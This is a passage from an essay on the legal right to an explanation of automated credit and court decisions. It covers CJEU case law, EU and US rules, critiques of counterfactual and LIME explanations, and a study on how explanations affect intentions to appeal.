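The Vienna court had worried that any company could give people incorrect information if CK had no way to verify the agency's account. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It pointed out that CK had a separate right to see her personal data and check that they were correct, and that those data could include the credit profile the operator had received. The agency also had to explain why that profile differed from the result it had shown her.

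The CJEU ruled that a company that wants to keep part of the explanation secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. Austria could no longer apply its rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access. An official or judge, perhaps with an expert's help, could compare the explanation with the formula even if CK never saw it. But this happens only if there is a dispute and someone with the necessary skill makes the comparison.

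The ruling settled whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. In February 2023, *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) reported that scholars still disputed this and that there was no case law on it. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the first judgment in CK's favour, and it decided only the questions about EU law, leaving her dispute to the Austrian court. Others may get an answer sooner. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

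### When a score counts as the decision

CK's case depended on an earlier ruling, CJEU (2023), about who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. That case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a person the Court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to reveal the individual factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and said that the lenders made the decisions.

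If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the lender couldn't have explained the score because it had never seen how it was calculated.

The GDPR right at issue covers a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects someone to a similar degree. The CJEU held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score.

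The ruling therefore depends on how lenders behave. A commentary published on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what banks do with a score. A bank that could show its officers often approve people with poor scores would have a better argument that the score was only advice.

Rijo explains that, under the guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than "a token review" to take a decision outside the rule, so an officer's signature isn't enough. The experiments on overreliance suggest that a token review is hard to tell from a real one, because officers who read every file may still accept most of the software's recommendations, including its mistakes. If an officer does weigh the case properly, the applicant may lose the GDPR right to have the score explained, even though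 the score still influenced the refusal.

### Three European rights

Two newer EU laws fill part of this gap. The Consumer Credit Directive covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
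|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The decision is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects | The credit assessment involves automated processing | The decision relies on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What the company must explain | The logic involved, its significance and the likely consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
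| What else she can ask for | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest the decision | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a review of the assessment and decision | Nothing further in this article |
| Start | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | Depends on the rules for high-risk systems |

Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring begin on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, so a claimant might argue that it is already in force. But it covers only systems the Act treats as high-risk, so it probably won't have much effect before that date.

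Article 86 may not matter to borrowers, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive takes its place for credit scoring. The directive is the most useful of the three for an applicant who has been refused credit, since she can ask for a review as well as an explanation without first proving that the officer simply accepted the score.

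All three laws leave open how much a company has to explain. In a 2023 case described by Górski, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to each factor across all cases. Such weights can give a misleading picture of an individual decision. A model might give income half the weight on average, yet reject a particular applicant mainly because of her credit history. The CJEU has since said that the GDPR right covers the result as well as the mechanism, which makes it harder for a company to disclose only average weights.

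### Decisions by language models

The CJEU's standard is harder to meet with a language model than with a credit score. A lender can calculate how much each input contributed to a score, though different methods may give different results. If a language model read the applicant's file and recommended refusal, the lender might have only the model's written reasoning, which can leave out a loan officer's remark in the file that determined the recommendation.

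In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority issued a consultation draft on the right to an explanation. According to a law firm's overview on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the draft suggests that if a company uses an opaque language model, it may be practically impossible to make automated decisions that comply with the law. The firm calls this one of the strictest positions so far, but the authority may soften it in the final version.

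The same overview argues that the law doesn't generally demand perfect explainability. A company can still describe the data it used, its policies, the version of the model, how it tested the model, and the opportunities for human review. These details are useful to a regulator, but they would be the same in every applicant's letter and would tell an applicant little about why the lender refused her in particular. Such a general explanation is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's view that the explanation should help her contest the decision.

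Rijo links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, and gives fraud-detection software locking a driver out of an app as a typical example of such a decision. A large fine gives companies a reason to put people back into these decisions, but a driver's chance of getting his account back depends on whether those people look at his case.

The United Kingdom, by contrast, has allowed companies to make significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026, as long as they provide safeguards, with an exception for especially sensitive data such as health records.

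### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it isn't enough for a lender to say that an applicant failed to meet its internal standards or that their score was too low. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, in standard phrases such as "balances on bankcard or revolving accounts too high compared to credit limits".

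This right is smaller than the European one, because the lender doesn't have to explain how the factors worked together. But the applicant doesn't have to go to court for the reasons, whereas CK spent years in court and got much less. The lender must either send the reasons with the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. If they mention defaults, she knows to look at her defaults.

In 2022, the CFPB published a circular on how these requirements apply to credit decisions based on complex algorithms. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) lists it among its sources. The circular is guidance, which later CFPB leadership can withdraw. Lenders that use complex models would still have to give specific reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require it. The guidance can affect how confident lenders are that the CFPB will enforce this duty.

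Several states are adding broader rules that begin in 2027. California's apply from 1 January to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Businesses will have to notify people before using it, respond to requests for information about it and, in some cases, let people opt out. A business can avoid these duties if a person reviews the output, knows how to use it and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI Act with SB 26-189. According to Mondaq, the new law can cover a system even if a person independently reviews each case, provided that the system's output materially influences the decision.

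California's rules may not apply to a lender whose loan officer is careful, but in Colorado applicants keep their rights even then, as long as the score made a real difference to the decision. Colorado's approach is closer to the Consumer Credit Directive.

### Can the explanation show that the decision was wrong?

Several papers from 2026 argue that a loan applicant may be unable to challenge a refusal even if the lender complies fully and sends her a faithful explanation in plain language.

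Górski argues that most technical methods of explanation serve developers who want to improve a model. When companies pass the results on to consumers, he says, they create a "regulatory fiction" in which they formally comply but nobody understands the explanation. He cites research in which lawyers were unsure what to make of passages that software had highlighted as important to its classification. A list of weights is unlikely to help a borrower if trained lawyers struggle with highlighted text.

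He wants lenders to give a justification instead. It would connect the facts of the case with the relevant law and contract terms in an argument that the applicant and a supervisor can follow. He compares the lender to a judge who relies on an expert. The judge doesn't have to describe how her brain reached the decision, but she can't simply write that the expert has decided. Similarly, a bank that buys a score from an agency should have to do more than repeat it.

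This would give the applicant something to dispute. If the lender writes that responsible lending rules out anyone with two recent defaults, she can reply that only one of them is hers, or that the contract says otherwise. But a lender can write a good justification without knowing why its software refused her. Górski accepts that the model's inner workings can stay closed. He also mentions *Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about the COMPAS risk score, in which the courts let the tool's maker keep its workings secret because the decision had a separate rationale. An applicant who suspects discrimination also needs the CJEU's standard, because it requires the company to describe what it actually did.

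Most research that tries to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so, according to a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, as reported in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). One attempt, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), matches the properties of common methods to the Act's requirements and ranks the methods by their potential to comply. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) presents explanations of a loan decision to a small group of legal experts. Both papers examine whether an explanation would satisfy the law, which a company needs to know. But an explanation could satisfy the law and still leave the applicant unable to spot a mistake.

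*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactual explanations, which the CJEU suggested, are an inefficient way to detect errors in the data or the computation. Suppose one of the applicant's two defaults belongs to somebody with the same name. The lender truthfully tells her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000. This statement describes how the model treats the record it has, including the false default, so it doesn't reveal the error, and she concludes that she has to earn more.

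A second paper, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), uses small constructed cases to show that an explanation can reveal a real error without giving any grounds against the decision it explains. In one case, a single number describes each person. The model refuses someone at 0.20 but would approve someone at 0.25, and the correct decision for both is refusal. The person at 0.20 receives a true counterfactual explanation: a value of 0.25 would have got her approved. The model's mistake is the approval at 0.25. Her refusal was correct, even though it looks unfair that such a small difference should matter.

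The same thing can happen with LIME, the method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one person. In another of the paper's cases, the model approves anyone who scores at least 0.5, and close to a person at x = 0.55 the LIME formula matches the model exactly:

g(x) = 2 − 2x

Her score is 0.9, so the model correctly approves her. But the score rises as x falls, even though values of x below 0.5 are supposed to count as a reason for refusal. Someone with an x of 0.46 would score 1.08 and also be approved. The explanation reveals a serious fault in the model, but not in the decision about her.

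These cases prove only that such situations are possible, and real models may rarely produce them. They do suggest that a regulator could make better use of these explanations than an applicant could. A regulator looks for errors anywhere in a system, so she can use an explanation that reveals one in a neighbouring case. The applicant has to show that the lender got her own case wrong, so she needs to know what the right decision would have been.

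A loan applicant can often challenge errors in her own data, because she knows the truth better than the lender does. A 2013 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, listed in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, found that 5% of consumers had errors on their credit reports that could lead to worse loan terms. If an applicant's file shows a false default, she can prove the mistake once she sees the file. The right to see and correct personal data is older and more limited than the right to an explanation, but it may help her more. She could learn from an explanation that the defaults affected the decision, and so know to check them.

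### Fewer appeals

A recent study of court decisions reports that explanations work, by a measure that should worry anyone who wants people to be able to challenge mistakes. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes the experiment, which researchers in Dublin ran with 859 UK adults. Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third read no explanation. They answered on seven-point scales:

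| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel the court had treated them with respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the effect. They say courts could use the results to strengthen trust and legitimacy.

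This view has some merit. A court owes people reasons even when it rules against them, and someone who understands a correct ruling may avoid paying for a hopeless appeal that would also take up judges' limited time. But trust and less desire to appeal are good results only if the ruling was right, and the reported figures don't separate right rulings from wrong ones.

Suppose that a court makes 100 rulings against people, 20 of them wrong, and that half of the people appeal, whether their ruling was right or wrong. That gives 40 appeals against right rulings and ten against wrong ones. If an explanation reassures everybody equally and cuts appeals by a fifth, 32 appeals against right rulings and eight against wrong ones remain. The court hears ten fewer appeals, but two people who would have challenged a wrong ruling accept it. An explanation that helped people check their ruling might instead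 reduce appeals against right rulings to 20 and raise appeals against wrong ones to 15. The total would then fall by 15 rather than ten.

Explaining how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as explaining the recommendation itself, which lowered it by 0.93 points. A general description of a system contains very little that could show whether it was right in a particular case, so most of the reassurance doesn't seem to have come from evidence about the ruling. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations made people more likely to adopt both right and wrong answers.

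The participants had nothing at stake, and people who had lost a real case might read an explanation more critically or take it to a lawyer. Even with an explanation, the participants' average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale. A better experiment would plant an error in half of the rulings, such as a debt that belonged to somebody else, and count how many people in each group appealed. If explanations lowered appeals even against the faulty rulings, a court or lender that provided explanations would be complying with the law while making its mistakes harder to correct.
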